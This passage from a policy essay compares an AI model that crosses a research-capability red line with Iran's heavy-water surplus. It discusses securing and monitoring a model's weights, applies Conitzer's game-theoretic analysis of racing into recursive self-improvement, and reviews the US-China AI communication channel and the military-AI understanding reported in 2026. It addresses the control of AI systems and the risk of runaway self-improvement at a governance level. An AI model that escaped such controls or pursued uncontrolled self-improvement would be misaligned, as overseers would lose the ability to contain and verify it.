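Iran's heavy water is a more recent case. A reactor that uses heavy water can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for weapons. Under the 2015 deal, Iran had to make any heavy water beyond its estimated needs of 130 tonnes available for export. The International Atomic Energy Agency measured Iran's stock at 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 tonnes that November.

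The excess was 0.7% the first time and less than 0.1% the second. Nobody attacked Iran over either excess. The agency reported both measurements, its director general raised concern about the November excess, and Iran sent heavy water abroad to bring its stock back down. Iran disputed that the estimate was a strict limit, and critics of the deal thought Iran was testing how much it could get away with. But other states could be patient because Iran had already removed the core of its heavy-water reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete, so an extra tonne of heavy water brought Iran no closer to a bomb.

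A trained model that crosses the line is harder to deal with than an oversized nuclear test, which is over in an instant, or surplus heavy water, which a tanker can take away. The model keeps its ability, and its owner can copy it onto a few hard drives, so inspectors could watch a company delete one copy without knowing whether another exists. The staff would remember how they trained it and could probably do it again for less money. By Amdahl's law, even a small excess in research judgment could speed up research a great deal.

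An agreement would therefore have to deal with a model that continues to exist. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre, and monitoring that centre closely. This works only if the controls were in place before anyone discovered the ability. If an employee had already copied the model elsewhere, later inspections could not prove that the copy was gone.

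### Why a state might carry on

An accidental crossing can become deliberate as soon as the state learns what it has, since it could then use the model to get ahead instead of suspending it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses a similar choice with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1, but each recursion does expected damage of r, which both players suffer equally.

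Conitzer considers two extreme cases. In one, the risks add up, so two recursions do twice the expected damage of one. In the other, the risks overlap completely, for example because recursion either always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the mirror image.

| This player | The other player | Payoff if risks add up | Payoff if risks overlap |
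|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Goes ahead | Holds back | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Holds back | Goes ahead | −r | −r |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |

If risks add up, the result depends on how large r is:

- At r = 1/4, both players go ahead, and each ends up with 1/2.
- At r = 3/4, each still does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0. This is the well-known Prisoner's Dilemma.
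- At r = 3/2, going ahead hurts a player more than it helps, so both hold back.

If risks overlap, r = 3/2 gives a different result. Both players do best if both hold back and receive 0. But if one player goes ahead, the other gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by joining in. It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to go ahead. Conitzer compares this with two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is already lighting candles, the other is no safer for going without them.

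Conitzer models a decision to start, but the game also fits a state that crossed the line by accident and must now decide whether to use its model. If the state believes its rival is holding back, it gains from going ahead only when r is below 1. If it believes its rival is already running a recursion, and risks overlap completely, it gains 1 by going ahead however large r is. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. Let k be the share of the damage from a second recursion that adds to the damage from the first. Then

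gain from going ahead when the rival already has = 1 − k × r

At r = 3/2, a state would join in if k were below two-thirds.

The gain from carrying on also determines how large a penalty would have to be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a state gains only 1/4 by going ahead while its rival holds back, so it would stop if it expected a larger penalty. If it thinks its rival is already racing and risks overlap, the expected penalty would have to exceed 1. A threat therefore works much better when the state making it can prove that it is itself holding back. This is a good reason for any inspections to go both ways, even if only one side has set off an alarm.

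States also fear falling behind, which the game leaves out by giving each player a benefit of 0 from the other's recursion. Adding a loss from the rival's lead would make a state worse off when its rival goes ahead, but it would not change the state's better reply if the loss were the same whether or not it joined in. If joining in would reduce the rival's lead, the state would have one more reason to join.

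Conitzer suggests that players may reach the bad outcome gradually, because everyone is used to pushing ahead and expects the others to continue. He also notes that real developers may never face a single moment of decision, but a clearly defined red line could create one. This would be especially useful when a model crosses the line by accident. If the agreed rule requires a state to suspend the model and invite inspectors, discovering it forces the state to make a choice that other states can see.

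### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have begun work on the first step of such a response. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced after their September 2026 summit in Washington that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical statement from the Chinese government.

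One side could use the channel to query the other, but it is unclear which incidents the channel would cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A programming model that turns out to be good at AI research harms nobody at first, so it would fall outside that definition. It would more likely fit the description given by his colleague Melanie Sisson, who included accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research among the possible incidents. Paul Triolo, the China specialist, thought the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information, and a report of a new research ability would be extremely sensitive.

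CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year and wanted to keep that lead. A leader who wants to protect a lead has less reason to suspend an unexpectedly capable model.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, 11 November 2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would help with disputes over how large a breach was, but a model can do AI research inside a company long before its release.

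Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to a remark by Trump quoted in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

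The US-China understanding on military AI limits what AI may decide in war and does not cover AI research. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. A red line on automated research would also have to specify how much human involvement is enough, but without the long-established rules that armies have about who may give an order.

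Distrust over chips continued that week. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Such rules also make verification harder, because Chinese companies that cannot buy or rent American chips will rely more on Chinese ones, and the United States has less chance of building location checks into those.

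None of these accounts, the latest from late November 2026, mentions an agreed threshold for AI research or a rule requiring each country to tell the other when a model reaches human level. They also report no results from the separate November session of the AI dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
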